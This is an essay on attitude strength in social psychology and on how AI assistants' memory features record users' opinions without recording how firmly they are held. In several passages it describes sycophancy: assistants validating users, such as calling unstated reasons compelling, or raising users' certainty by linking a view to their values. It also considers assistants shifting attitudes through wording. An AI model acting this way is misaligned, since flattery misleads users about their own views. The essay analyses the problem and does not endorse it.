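# Representing the Strength of a User's Attitudes in Personalized AI Assistants

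## What a position on a scale records and what it leaves out

Attitude strength is social psychologists' term for how durable a person's attitude is and how much it affects what the person thinks and does. They study it because two people can give the same answer to an opinion question, but one gives the same answer a year later and acts on it while the other drops the view within days. Attitude strength now matters for conversational AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because they keep information about each user between conversations and use it to personalize their answers. Much of that information is about what the user likes, wants or believes. It usually records that the user holds a view but includes little about how firmly they hold it. This omission causes the most trouble when users change their minds, especially after talking with the assistant itself.

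### Attitudes and positions

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something as good or bad to some degree. People can have attitudes towards almost anything. *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter by Tormala and Rucker (2025), mentions political candidates, workplace policies, paintings and home towns. The chapter treats an attitude as an overall judgement that summarises a person's thoughts, feelings and memories about a thing. Researchers usually measure an attitude by asking for a rating on a scale that runs from against to in favour. The point the person picks is their position. It gives only the direction of the attitude and its extremity, meaning its distance from the neutral midpoint.

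People with different attitudes can give the same rating on a scale, and the rating alone doesn't distinguish them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each rate the statement "I should stop eating meat" at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Ana is sure of her view, cares about it and has no mixed feelings. Ben has strong reasons on both sides, but the reasons for stopping are slightly stronger. Chloe had never thought about it until someone asked her, and she made up an answer.

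Survey researchers have known for decades that a rating of 50 can come from someone who does not care or from someone who cares and feels torn. Tormala and Rucker recount that much of the early work on mixed feelings went into finding separate scales for people's positive and negative reactions, to distinguish mixed feelings from indifference. Ben's 70 also leaves out his mixed feelings, though the omission is less obvious than it would be with a 50.

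*Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (Miller and Peterson, 2004) summarizes an influential model of survey answers by the political scientists Zaller and Feldman. On this model, most people carry considerations on both sides of most issues. When asked for their opinion, they quickly put together an answer from whatever comes to mind first, which depends on what they have been thinking about recently. A sincere answer can therefore change from one week to the next. Some psychologists go further and argue that people construct all their attitudes on the spot. According to Tormala and Rucker, the general consensus is that people can store attitudes in memory and retrieve them, though they may build some afresh. Chloe is presumably building her view when asked, whereas Ana is retrieving one she already holds.

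### Strength and its predictors

Psychologists mostly follow Krosnick and Petty (1995), who defined strong attitudes as those that are durable and have impact. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022) divides durability into lasting over time and resisting attempts at change, and impact into shaping how a person takes in information and guiding what they do. A voter with a strong liking for a candidate will still like her in six months, dismiss the other party's attacks, read ambiguous news about her generously and turn out to vote for her. A voter whose liking is weak may do none of this, even if both voters chose the same position on the scale.

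The marks of a strong attitude are not independent of each other, since an attitude can guide later behaviour only if it lasts. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports a similar pattern for intentions to exercise, which are closely related to attitudes. Across seven studies, these intentions correlated with later physical activity at 0.60 when they had stayed stable and at 0.27 when they had not.

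An observer can usually see these marks only afterwards. To learn that an attitude was durable one has to wait, and to learn that it was resistant someone has to attack it. Researchers therefore look for strength properties, features of an attitude that they can measure now and that tend to go with strength later. They have proposed a dozen or so, and Miller and Peterson concentrate on the four with the longest record in political science:

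- Certainty is a person's confidence in their own attitude, made up of clarity (knowing what one thinks) and correctness (believing it is right).
- Importance is how much the person cares about the attitude.
- Ambivalence is having both positive and negative reactions to the same thing; it is structural if the reactions are mixed and felt if the person also experiences conflict.
- Accessibility is how quickly and easily the attitude comes to mind.

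Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, argue that durability and impact define a strong attitude, whereas certainty, importance, ambivalence and similar properties merely predict one. Much of the older literature treated certainty or importance as strength itself, but they argue that under some conditions a predictor fails or even predicts the opposite. This can happen with extremity, which also counts as a strength property. In work from the 1960s that Tormala and Rucker describe, people endorsed truisms such as the value of daily tooth-brushing in extreme terms but were easily swayed by arguments against them, because they had never had to defend these beliefs. In a 2010 study, a hard choice between two options left people with a more extreme liking for the one they chose, but that liking was often more vulnerable to slight negative feedback. A later review with a similar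 title, *Attitude Strength* (2023), adds another exception, which is that people whose certainty has been challenged may act to restore it, so a weaker attitude sometimes leads to more extreme behaviour.

More extreme attitudes are stronger on average, so a position gives some indication of strength. In one study, people with more extreme views on employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech changed their positions less when an interviewer raised counterpoints. But this indication is the same for everyone at 70, so it cannot distinguish the strength of Ana's attitude from that of Ben's or Chloe's.

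The other properties can be better predictors. Conner and colleagues followed 477 British adults for two months from December 2020 and measured their attitudes to protective behaviours against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering. Certainty, importance and felt ambivalence each predicted how stable an attitude would be, even when the researchers tested them alongside five other predictors, and importance was the strongest predictor of attitude strength overall. People in Britain were thinking about these behaviours a lot that winter, so the result may not apply to topics people rarely consider. It does suggest that the properties carry separate information, which fits with factor studies in which they do not reduce to a single factor. For example, we could know that Ben is certain he should stop eating meat without knowing whether he feels torn about it.

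### How assistants record opinions

A user record is whatever an assistant stores or infers about a user and uses in later answers. Users write some of it themselves, as in ChatGPT's custom instructions field, where they can say what the assistant should know and how it should respond. Other parts are extracted memories, which are short statements the software takes from a conversation. The rest is a summary that a background process compiles from many conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources.

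ChatGPT's memory now relies more on summaries. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system, the first version in April 2024 wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. From April 2025 it could also draw on past chats in the background, and in 2026 that process became the basis of the system. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that users now see a prose profile, with sections for work, hobbies or travel, instead of a bulleted list of facts.

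Anthropic has moved the other way. Claude used to compile summaries after conversations, but it now saves separate topics while the user is chatting, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Users can open each topic as a short file and edit or delete it. By default, Claude does not store politics, religious beliefs or health, though Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains how users can switch such topics on. It is hard to say whether a view about eating meat counts as a sensitive belief or an ordinary food preference.

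*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what stored opinions look like. The researchers analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of people who had donated their data. In 96% of cases they detected no request from the user to save anything. About half the entries contained psychological information, most often a preference, wish or goal. One participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This entry records the direction of the user's attitude but not how extreme it is.

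The Nirvana entry was unusual in going beyond what the person had typed. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had written, and they regard the portrait as largely faithful. But being faithful to a user's words does not solve the problem here. An entry saying that Chloe thinks she should stop eating meat would be faithful to her words and look exactly like Ana's.

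Prose summaries leave more room for nuance. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the summary it was keeping of his conversations. One entry read "User is an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", followed by the months in which the topic had come up (Willison, 2025, *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*). "Avid" and "particular fondness" describe the strength of his interest, but ChatGPT based them on how often pelicans appeared in his chats, including in jokes and fictional scenarios. How often a person mentions something is at best a rough guide to how much they care about it.

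Research systems are starting to store more than the bare statement. *HabitusMem* (2026) criticizes existing memories for recording what a user said or did without establishing what that history implies about the user now. *EvoMemState* (2026) has a language model label each memory as a preference, belief, fact, experience or constraint, and attach a time, a source and a confidence value. That value is most naturally read as confidence in the entry, so a system could be almost certain that Chloe answered 70 even if she had no confidence in her answer.

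These details matter because products act on an entry once it exists. The Decoder reports that OpenAI gives being vegetarian as an example of a preference ChatGPT should act on from then on, and that ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3% over successive versions. A single remark can be enough. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Using a stored remark this way is harmless when the user is choosing lunch, but riskier when the remark is an opinion the user wants help thinking about.

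The risk is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or deferring to a user when the assistant should correct, qualify or resist what the user says. Planning meatless dinners for Ana is not sycophantic, because the assistant has no reason to resist. It would be sycophantic to tell Chloe that her reasons for giving up meat are compelling when she has not given any. Dash and colleagues list sycophancy among the weaknesses that personalization may worsen, and there is some evidence that user records make models agree more.

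### From 70 to 40

A month later Ana, Ben and Chloe rate the same statement again. Each has talked with an assistant in the meantime, and each now rates it 40.

The drop takes all three users across the midpoint, from leaning towards giving up meat to leaning against it, so it probably matters more than an equal fall from 100 to 70. In a study of US congressional elections that Tormala and Rucker describe, voting differed most between people just below neutral and people just above it, and much less between mild and extreme supporters of a candidate. If food choices work like voting, an assistant has good reason to respond to the drop. An assistant that keeps only the latest position will replace 70 with 40 for all three users and start suggesting meat dishes.

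Before it does so, there are three questions to ask. The first is whether the attitude itself changed or the person's answers just varied at random. Chloe put together an answer from whatever came to mind on each occasion, so her answers may differ only because different things came to mind. That explanation is much less plausible for Ana, who had a settled view to report.

A real change in attitude is fragile if it is likely to fade or reverse. Ben may sincerely have moved to 40 and still go back to 70 the next time something reminds him of his reasons for stopping. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe two people, one who later reports exactly the same opinion and one whose opinion shifts, and ask which attitudes endure. That question applies to a newly changed attitude as much as to an old one.

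A change is induced if it would not have happened without some outside influence, here mainly the assistant's. The timing of a change does not show whether it was induced. All three people talked with an assistant before their ratings fell, but Ben may have asked it only for a soup recipe.

Whether an assistant induced a change in someone's view does not settle how long the change will last. Suppose the assistant induced a change in Ana's view by showing her evidence about nutrition that was new to her. She checked the evidence, and two years later she is still at 40. Ben, without anyone's prompting, decides during a fortnight when he is tired of cooking that giving up meat is too much trouble. His view has really changed, but he is back at 70 when the fortnight is over.

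Whether Chloe's attitude changed is the first question in one respect, because if it didn't, there is no attitude change that could last or need explaining. Her answers still differ, though, and the assistant could have caused that difference, for instance by bringing arguments for eating meat to her mind shortly before she gave the second number.

The strength properties can help the assistant judge whether an attitude moved and whether the change will last. They are far less useful for finding the cause of the change, because Ana can be just as sure of a view she took from the assistant as of one she worked out herself. To tell the two apart, the assistant would need some record of how the view arose, including whether she or the assistant raised it first.

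## Certainty about one's own view

Psychologists have probably studied certainty more than any other strength property over the past twenty years, according to Tormala and Rucker. Ana's certainty is about her own attitude toward meat.

*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (Rucker, Tormala and colleagues, 2014) points out that there is no objective measure of certainty. Researchers can test what people know about nutrition, or time their answers to see how readily a view comes to mind, but they have to ask people how certain they are. An assistant that never asks can only guess from how a user writes, and some people write confidently about everything.

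### Extremity, knowledge and accuracy

A person can be certain of a moderate view. Someone who has followed the plans for a new bus lane for months may be quite sure that the lane is slightly better than nothing. People with extreme attitudes tend to be more certain of them, but Tormala and Rucker describe the correlations between strength properties as modest.

Certainty also differs from knowledge. People who feel well informed are more certain, but how informed they feel often has little to do with how much they know. Tormala and Rucker report that people feel more knowledgeable when they think their friends know the topic well, or when they have access to the internet. Rucker and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people grew more confident as they received more information, but no more accurate.

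Accuracy is harder to separate from certainty, because it is not clear what would make an attitude accurate. A person who is confident that smoking has no effect on cancer is overconfident, because the belief is false. It makes much less sense to call someone overconfident for being sure that they enjoy smoking. Rucker and colleagues use this contrast to explain why they leave overconfidence aside. Ana's attitude falls somewhere in between. Whether she should stop eating meat is an evaluation, but she bases it partly on beliefs about nutrition and farming that could be false. An assistant can correct a false belief, but it has no comparable way to show that she is too sure of the attitude as a whole.

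### Clarity and correctness

The question "How certain are you?" combines clarity (being sure what one's attitude is) and correctness (being sure that attitude is right), so Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker asked people about each separately in a set of experiments in 2007. For example, a person can be sure that they detest coriander without thinking that people who like it are mistaken.

Prislin (2012), in *Populism vs. elitism*, explains that people who share a view with many others may come to see it as objective. They can then be confident that they are right without knowing very clearly what they think. If Chloe learned that most of her friends disapprove of eating meat, she might become surer that disapproval is right but still be unclear about how strongly she herself disapproves.

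The 2007 experiments showed that some experiences raise clarity and others raise correctness. In one, which Tormala and Rucker describe, undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy. The researchers then told some of them that most other students shared their view, whatever it was, and told others that very few did. Students who believed they were in the majority were more certain, specifically that their attitude was correct. In another experiment, people who expressed an attitude several times gained clarity but not correctness, probably because repetition makes a view come to mind more easily and people take that ease as a sign that they know what they think. Blankenship, Kane and Machacek (2022), in *Values and attitude certainty*, cite research in which people who shared an opinion with an attentive listener also became clearer about it but no surer that it was correct.

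People who are clear about their view also tend to be sure it is correct. Blankenship and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the two in one of their studies. They are still worth distinguishing because they have different consequences. People who are clear about a view are more willing to share it, while people who think it is correct also want to persuade others. For an assistant, Ana saying "I know where I stand on this" is therefore different from Ana saying "anyone who looks into it will agree with me".

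Outside the laboratory, repetition may change a person's position and make an opinion seem more popular, as well as raising clarity. Brauer (1995) describes an experiment in which people stated their attitudes to several political issues, some more often than others. The more often they answered about an issue, the more extreme their attitude became. In six experiments, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found that people judged an opinion to be more widespread when they had heard it repeatedly, even if they knew that only one person had repeated it. An assistant that keeps restating a user's opinion might therefore give the user a mild sense that others agree, and so raise correctness as well as clarity. This is a guess from experiments on people, and Weaver and colleagues did not measure certainty.

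### When certainty changes and position does not

Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What doesn't kill me makes me stronger*, asked people to write counterarguments to a message that opposed their view. Everyone read the same message, but the researchers led some people to believe its arguments were strong and others to believe they were weak. Neither group ended up closer to the message's position than a control group that had read nothing. Only the people who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain of their original view than the control group.

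People who resisted a strong attack on their view became more certain of it, seemingly because they reasoned that a view must be sound if it survives such an attack. This happened only when they noticed that they had resisted. The added certainty affected how they responded to later attacks and how well their intentions matched their attitudes. Rucker and colleagues add that the effect depends on whether people think the message came from an expert, and that it is more likely among people who enjoy thinking hard or are not distracted.

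Resisting a message can also make people less certain of their own view. In later experiments, this happened to people who struggled to resist and to people who thought they had rejected the message for a bad reason. Tormala and Rucker note that this loss of certainty can make people easier to persuade later.

Suppose Ana, whose position is 70, asks her assistant for the best case for eating meat. She reads it, thinks of replies and stays at 70. If she thought the case was good and her replies came easily, she is probably surer than before. If she could barely answer it, she may be less sure and easier to persuade next time. An assistant that stores only her position would record no change in either case.

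### How people judge their own certainty

Rucker and colleagues sort the known influences on certainty into six appraisals, which are judgements people make about the basis for their attitude. The more favourably people judge that basis, the more certain they become.

| Appraisal | The question a person asks | An experiment that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is my information true? | People who tasted two peanut butters were more confident of their preference than people who only inspected the packaging. |
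| Completeness | Do I have enough information, and have I thought enough? | People were less certain of their opinion of a bicycle when a prompt had drawn their attention to a feature that the description then left out. |
| Relevance | Does my information bear on the question? | People were less certain when they believed that a speaker's good looks had influenced them. |
| Legitimacy | Is it fair to go by this? | Students lost certainty when they thought they had rejected a message just because few people supported it, and thought this a poor reason. |
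| Importance | Does my information concern what matters most? | People choosing which of two patients to help first were more certain when they went by general health than by age or mental state. |
| Feeling | Does my view feel right? | Among people with moderate views on doctor-assisted suicide, those who had to think of three supporting arguments were more certain than those who had to think of seven. |

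People are more certain of a view when they believe they have thought about it carefully, even if that belief is wrong. In one experiment, mentally tired people believed they had read a toothpaste advertisement more thoroughly than other readers did, and they were more certain of their opinion of the toothpaste. In another, experimenters told people that they had listed more thoughts about an issue than most others had, which made them feel thoughtful and therefore more certain.

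The scheme's weakness is that it can explain too much. Anger, for instance, might raise certainty because angry people feel sure of things, or lower it because anger is unpleasant. Rucker and colleagues allow for both, depending on which appraisal is stronger. Most of the experiments behind the scheme did not measure the appraisals, so the explanations were largely worked out after the results were known.

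One of Rucker and colleagues' testable predictions is that a longer message will leave people more certain than a shorter one because it seems more complete. Nobody had tested this when they wrote. It would be worth testing on AI assistants, which can give a long answer to almost any question.

### The false-feedback study

Blankenship and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people believe that an attitude comes from their values. For their first study they recruited 190 undergraduates and told them it was about reading skills. The students read an editorial calling for an end to civil rights policies and wrote down up to six thoughts about it. For some of them, a computer then appeared to spend five seconds calculating how far these thoughts rested on their important values. It gave one group a score of 2 out of 10 and another a score of 9, whatever they had written. A control group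 received no score. All the students then rated civil rights policies, and rated how clear they were about their attitude and how correct they thought it was. These are the averages, on scales from 1 to 9:

| | No feedback | Score of 2 | Score of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.59 | 5.57 | 6.36 |
| Correctness | 4.92 | 5.18 | 5.57 |
| Position | 5.45 | 5.85 | 5.64 |

The high score raised clarity but did not reliably change position. The low score had no effect on clarity, so students seem to have accepted the result only when it was flattering.

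Blankenship and colleagues conclude that basing an attitude in values raises clarity more than correctness. They have good evidence that clarity rose, but less convincing evidence that correctness stayed the same. Compared with the control group, students with the high score were 0.77 points higher on clarity and 0.65 points higher on correctness. The overall test for correctness just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08), and in the other two studies correctness was again higher, but not significantly. The effect on clarity remained when the researchers adjusted for correctness, while the effect on correctness disappeared when they adjusted for clarity, which supports their conclusion. There may still be a small effect on correctness that these studies had too few participants to confirm.

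The researchers assumed that the editorial went against the students' views because a separate group had rated civil rights policies at 6.97 out of 9. They did not measure the 190 students' own views beforehand. The students' ratings afterwards were much closer to the middle of the scale, so the editorial may have persuaded some of them, but we can't tell without a comparison group that didn't read it.

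In the second study, the computer told all 97 students that their thoughts rested strongly on values. For some it named equality, social justice and broadmindedness, and for others ambition, social power and wealth. Among students who cared much more about the first set, clarity was 7.3 when the computer named that set and 5.85 when it named the second. Among the other students, there was no reliable difference. False feedback evidently works better when it names something the person cares about.

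The third study used the scores of 2 and 9 again, with 150 students. Those with the high score were again clearer about their attitude (6.57 against 5.64). They also believed they had resisted the editorial more successfully (6.02 against 5.09), though their positions were much the same, and were more willing to discuss their view in public or support it in a petition (5.62 against 4.88). The study consisted of one session on one topic, so it did not test whether the extra clarity would have lasted even a week.

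An assistant can easily make the same kind of remark. Suppose Chloe says that perhaps she should give up meat, and the assistant, drawing on her user record, replies that this fits her concern for animals. If she reacts as the students did, she will feel that she knows her own mind better, even though she has learned nothing about meat and her position may not have changed. The assistant is also better placed to produce this effect than the computer in the experiment, because it can choose a value that she has already said she holds.

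This is an inference, since Blankenship and colleagues did not study assistants, but experiments in which sycophantic AI raised users' certainty make it more plausible. The cases also differ in that the students' scores were fake, whereas the assistant may be right about Chloe. If she cares about animals and had not made the connection, pointing it out helps her, and she has good reason to feel clearer. But she would probably feel clearer even if the assistant were wrong, so it would be safer to ask her whether anything she cares about bears on the question.

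### Does certainty predict whether a view will last?

There is a good deal of evidence that attitudes held with more certainty are more stable and harder to change. Rucker and colleagues cite a study in which people who were certain of their view of a new exam policy were more likely to resist an attempt to change it. In another study, people who were more certain of their attitude to a political candidate were more likely to have a similar attitude ten or more days later. Certainty also predicted stability in Conner and colleagues' British study of COVID-19 behaviours.

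People who are certain of a view may resist changing it because they think it would take a lot of evidence to prove them wrong, because they argue back harder, or because they pay less attention to new information, which they feel they do not need. Knowing which reason applies would help an assistant correct a user's mistake, but the assistant cannot infer it from how certain the user is.

Certainty does not always predict whether people will keep their view. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020) used a telephone survey that asked registered voters in Florida for their position on abortion in early 1999 and again that June. Of the 418 people who answered both times, 104 changed their answer. The survey measured certainty by asking people how much they agreed that their views on abortion were "absolutely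 correct". Overall, certainty did not predict who would change, and it predicted stability only among people whose feelings were relatively unmixed.

This survey was an imperfect test because it asked only one question about certainty, which covered correctness but not clarity, and it recorded positions as categories such as pro-choice and pro-life, which missed smaller shifts. But Luttrell and colleagues note that earlier findings on certainty and stability were also mixed. In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) explain this by proposing that certainty amplifies whatever an attitude already tends to do, so it can make a person with mixed feelings easier to persuade. If they are right, an assistant that knew only that Ben was certain could not tell whether his view was likely to last.

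### A new conviction and an old doubt

Suppose Ana moved from 70 to 40 yesterday after a long conversation with her assistant, and today she says she is certain of her new view. Experiments from 2004 show how people can become certain of a view so quickly. People who tried to find fault with a persuasive message and failed became more certain of their new attitude than people who had not looked for faults. They apparently concluded that the message must be right if they could not refute it.

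So Ana may well be reporting her certainty correctly, but it is less clear that her new view will last. In a 2006 experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, people learned good things about one man and bad things about another. The researchers then told half of them that the descriptions had been swapped, and these people reversed their opinions. They gave the same ratings as people who had held those opinions from the start, and they reported no conflict. Yet they examined new information about the two men more carefully, as people do when they have doubts. An old attitude can apparently leave traces that a person does not report.

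Ana's certainty also depends on the arguments she was trying to answer, which the assistant chose and worded. If it left out the best reply to them, her failure to think of one is only weak evidence that the view is right. An assistant should believe her when she says she is certain, but it should not take her certainty as independent confirmation of what it told her.

Suppose Dana has not eaten meat for twenty years, and when a friend asks whether eating meat is wrong, she says she isn't sure. Her certainty is low, but her behaviour has been steady for longer than any of the experiments could test.

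She may know exactly how she feels about eating meat and be unsure only whether everyone else should feel the same, in which case she has clarity without correctness. If she is unsure in both senses, her twenty years of meatless dinners could still reflect a strong attitude, since certainty is only a predictor of strength. They could also reflect a weak one, if she has kept going out of habit or because her husband does the cooking.

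An assistant that knew only that Dana was unsure of her view on eating meat might conclude that she was ready to change and suggest a chicken recipe. Even if her attitude is weak, chicken is a poor prediction of what she will have for dinner. People who are unsure also aren't always open-minded. In one set of studies, less certain people showed a greater preference for reading things that supported their side when the available information was unfamiliar. Dana may also care a great deal about not eating meat, and the assistant can't tell whether she does from her answer about certainty.

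## Importance and accessibility

Dana's twenty years without meat may reflect the importance of her attitude, or how much she cares about not eating meat. Importance is easy to confuse with accessibility, which is how readily an attitude comes to mind. Miller and Peterson point out that political scientists have used the word "salience" for both. The same confusion is likely with a user record because it mainly shows what a person has brought up, which may be something they care about or something that just happened to be on their mind.

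An attitude's importance affects its accessibility, but apparently not the other way round. Miller and Peterson describe experiments by Bizer and Krosnick (2001), who made people's attitudes more accessible and found that this did not make the attitudes seem more important to them. Their follow-up studies found that importance does make an attitude more accessible. If Dana cares about not eating meat, she will probably think of it often. But another user may often think about vegetarian food because he works in a restaurant, not because it is important to him.

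### Why people care about some attitudes

Schumann and Zohny explain in *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* (2025) that importance is not a judgement about what most people care about or ought to care about.

Personal importance also differs from national importance, which is a judgement about how much an issue matters to the country. Early studies suggested that personal importance affects behaviour and national importance does not, but most of them measured the two differently. They asked people to rate how much a listed issue mattered to them personally, but to name the country's most important problems without a list. Miller and Krosnick (2001), whose work Miller and Peterson summarize, used both methods to measure each kind of importance. People who cared about an issue personally were more likely to vote on it, write to politicians, give money and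 go to meetings. Thinking the issue important for the country made no difference. So if Chloe tells her assistant that meat production is one of the world's biggest problems, this is poor evidence that she cares about her own view on eating meat.

According to Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, people care more about a policy if they think it affects their material interests, if it matters to people close to them, or if it bears on their core values. The relative importance of these factors depends on the topic. Schumann and Zohny cite research in which self-interest mainly determined how much people cared about racial segregation, while self-interest and values mattered about equally for abortion.

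Why a person cares about an issue may affect how long they keep caring. If Ana cares about the issue mainly because her partner does, she may care less after they separate. If she cares because she values animals' lives, a separation should make little difference. This is a guess, but if it is right, an assistant should note why she cares, not just that she cares.

### What people do about the attitudes they care about

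Eaton and colleagues report studies by Visser and colleagues in which people who attached more importance to a policy were much more interested in further information about it. Knowing a lot about the policy did not have this effect. When people read conflicting evidence, those who cared more moved less towards the middle, while those who knew more had a weak tendency to move towards it.

Schumann and Zohny describe a theory that people also think harder about information on important topics, so they know more about those topics and their attitudes come to mind more easily. But people also learn about many things they don't care about. In Visser and colleagues' studies, how much people knew about a policy depended on how closely they followed the news. An assistant therefore can't infer from a well-informed question that the user cares much about the answer.

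Importance also helps predict whether people act. In an election study, Visser and colleagues measured how much people cared about their view on a policy and how certain they were of it. Importance and certainty each predicted whether people said they would vote, but only importance predicted whether they did. Certainty instead predicted whether people would find only their own candidate acceptable. People who were certain and also cared were especially likely to write to officials or attend public meetings. If Ben is certain that he should cook less meat but does not care very much, he may sincerely tell his assistant that he will join a vegetarian cooking class and then never go.

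People tend to become angry or irritated when someone challenges an attitude they care about. Schumann and Zohny report that these feelings partly explain why important attitudes are harder to change.

### Moral conviction

A moral conviction is an attitude based on a person's beliefs about right and wrong. People usually care about their moral convictions, but they also care about many things that aren't moral issues, such as whether they can park outside their house. And someone can think it wrong to keep a library book too long without caring much about it. *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* therefore lists moral basis and importance as separate features of an attitude. To measure the moral basis of people's views on a junk food tax, the researchers asked them how much they agreed, for example, that their attitude was "based on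 strong moral principles".

Suppose Ana doesn't eat meat because she thinks killing animals for food is wrong, while Ben gave it up mainly because his doctor is worried about his heart. They may care equally, but they need different answers from an assistant. Ben might welcome a suggestion to eat meat only on Sundays. Ana probably would not, because she would still think it wrong. If new research showed that lean meat was harmless, Ben would have a reason to reconsider, but Ana would not. The entry "cares a lot about not eating meat" would be true of both, so it would not help the assistant decide how to answer each of them.

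### A test with person-first language

Schumann and Zohny studied whether a small change in wording has less effect on important attitudes. Their study was a registered report, so they committed to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The change was to person-first language, such as "people with a physical disability" instead of "the physically disabled". Earlier studies had found that such wording can reduce prejudice, but by very different amounts for different groups. Schumann and Zohny predicted that it would have less effect on negative attitudes that people care about more, and they expected people to care more about violent crime than about disability.

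British adults first rated several topics for how positively they saw them and how important the topics were to them. A week later, each person answered questions about one group under one description, or about "most people". The researchers then excluded participants who misremembered the description or belonged to one of the groups, which left 522. These are the averages on scales from 1 to 5:

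| | "Violent criminals" | "People who have committed a violent crime" | "The physically disabled" | "People with a physical disability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative stereotypes | 3.88 | 3.49 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Negative feelings | 4.25 | 3.86 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Unwillingness to have contact | 4.50 | 4.08 | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| Positive stereotypes | 2.63 | 2.58 | 3.79 | 3.49 |
| Dehumanization | 3.50 | 3.40 | 2.21 | 2.38 |

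For violent crime, person-first wording reduced negative stereotypes, negative feelings and unwillingness to have contact. For disability, it had no reliable effect on these, and it slightly lowered positive stereotypes and raised dehumanization. So the wording helped with the topic that people rated as more important (3.64 out of 5, against 3.27 for disability), the reverse of what Schumann and Zohny had predicted.

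Schumann and Zohny's study does not show that important attitudes are easier to change. The planned test needed two groups that participants saw negatively, but they did not see disability that way. They rated it 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is close to neutral, although the researchers call it strongly positive. Participants' negative feelings about disabled people were also so low that better wording could hardly reduce them. When the researchers instead compared people who cared more about violent crime with people who cared less, they found no convincing evidence that importance changed the effect of the wording.

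The claim that important attitudes resist influence therefore still rests on older evidence and on studies such as Conner and colleagues' research on COVID-19 behaviours. Schumann and Zohny's measure of importance may also have been too broad, because it covered violent crime as a topic. Someone who worries a lot about mugging may not care much about their opinion of muggers.

Wording may also avoid the resistance that an argument would meet. If anger at a challenge helps protect important attitudes, a mere description may not provoke that anger. An assistant might then influence an attitude Ana cares about more easily through its choice of words than through its arguments. The experiment did not test this, since nobody in it read an argument.

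### Attitudes as links in memory

Much of the research on accessibility builds on work by the psychologist Russell Fazio. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) describes an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. Just as "bread" makes people think of "butter", a cockroach makes them think "yuck". If the link is strong, the evaluation comes to mind whenever the person encounters the object, whether or not they want it to. If the link is weak or missing, they have to work out what they think.

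Researchers measure the strength of the link by timing people's answers. In *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, Powell and Fazio (1984) had people fill in a survey on which they expressed their attitude to an issue zero, one, three or six times, then asked for the attitude again and timed the answer. Repetition made people faster, even though it taught them nothing new about the issue. The relation was curved, so extra repetitions did not all have the same effect.

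Repetition apparently works this way only when people express an evaluation, not when they just see the word. Fazio describes experiments in which people read words such as "holiday" and "disease" aloud, often 40 times each, in a task where it did not matter whether they liked what the words named. Afterwards, these words called up an evaluation less readily than similar words they had not been reading. The result was the same when the test came a day later.

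An accessible attitude can also make it harder to notice that something has changed. In other experiments that Fazio describes, some people repeatedly rated how attractive they found photographs of students, while others estimated the students' heights. The people who had rated attractiveness later had more trouble spotting photographs that the researchers had slightly altered. Similarly, a user who has complained about a restaurant for years might not notice that it has improved.

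Fazio, Powell and Williams (1989), in *The Role of Attitude Accessibility in the Attitude-to-Behavior Process*, found that people's choices among products matched their attitudes better when those attitudes were more accessible. Whether a product stood in the front or back row had more influence on people whose attitudes were less accessible. The evidence is mixed. Eaton and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which accessible attitudes predicted behaviour no better than others, although attitudes held with certainty predicted it better.

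Barnes and Shavitt (2023), in *In What Ways Do Accessible Attitudes Ease Decision Making?*, ran 25 studies with 6,162 people from a range of cultures to test which classic findings hold up. Making attitudes more accessible reliably made people choose faster. It also brought their choices closer to their attitudes when the situation resembled the original experiments, but not when they had to consider what others wanted. An assistant can probably rely on Ben's most accessible tastes when it suggests his lunch, but less so when he is cooking for his family.

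### Ready-made attitudes and improvised answers

Fazio describes a continuum from ready-made attitudes to "nonattitudes", where a person has no stored evaluation. A college basketball fan already has evaluations of dozens of teams, coaches and players, while someone who ignores the sport until the office runs a prediction contest has to form them on the spot.

The idea of nonattitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared the answers the same Americans gave to survey questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. The answers looked much as they would have if a small group held firm opinions and everyone else tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on it but answered anyway.

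Others blamed the questions for the instability. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of it was measurement error. A person with a steady opinion may answer a vague question differently each time because none of the options quite fits. When Achen corrected for this error statistically, people's opinions looked far more stable.

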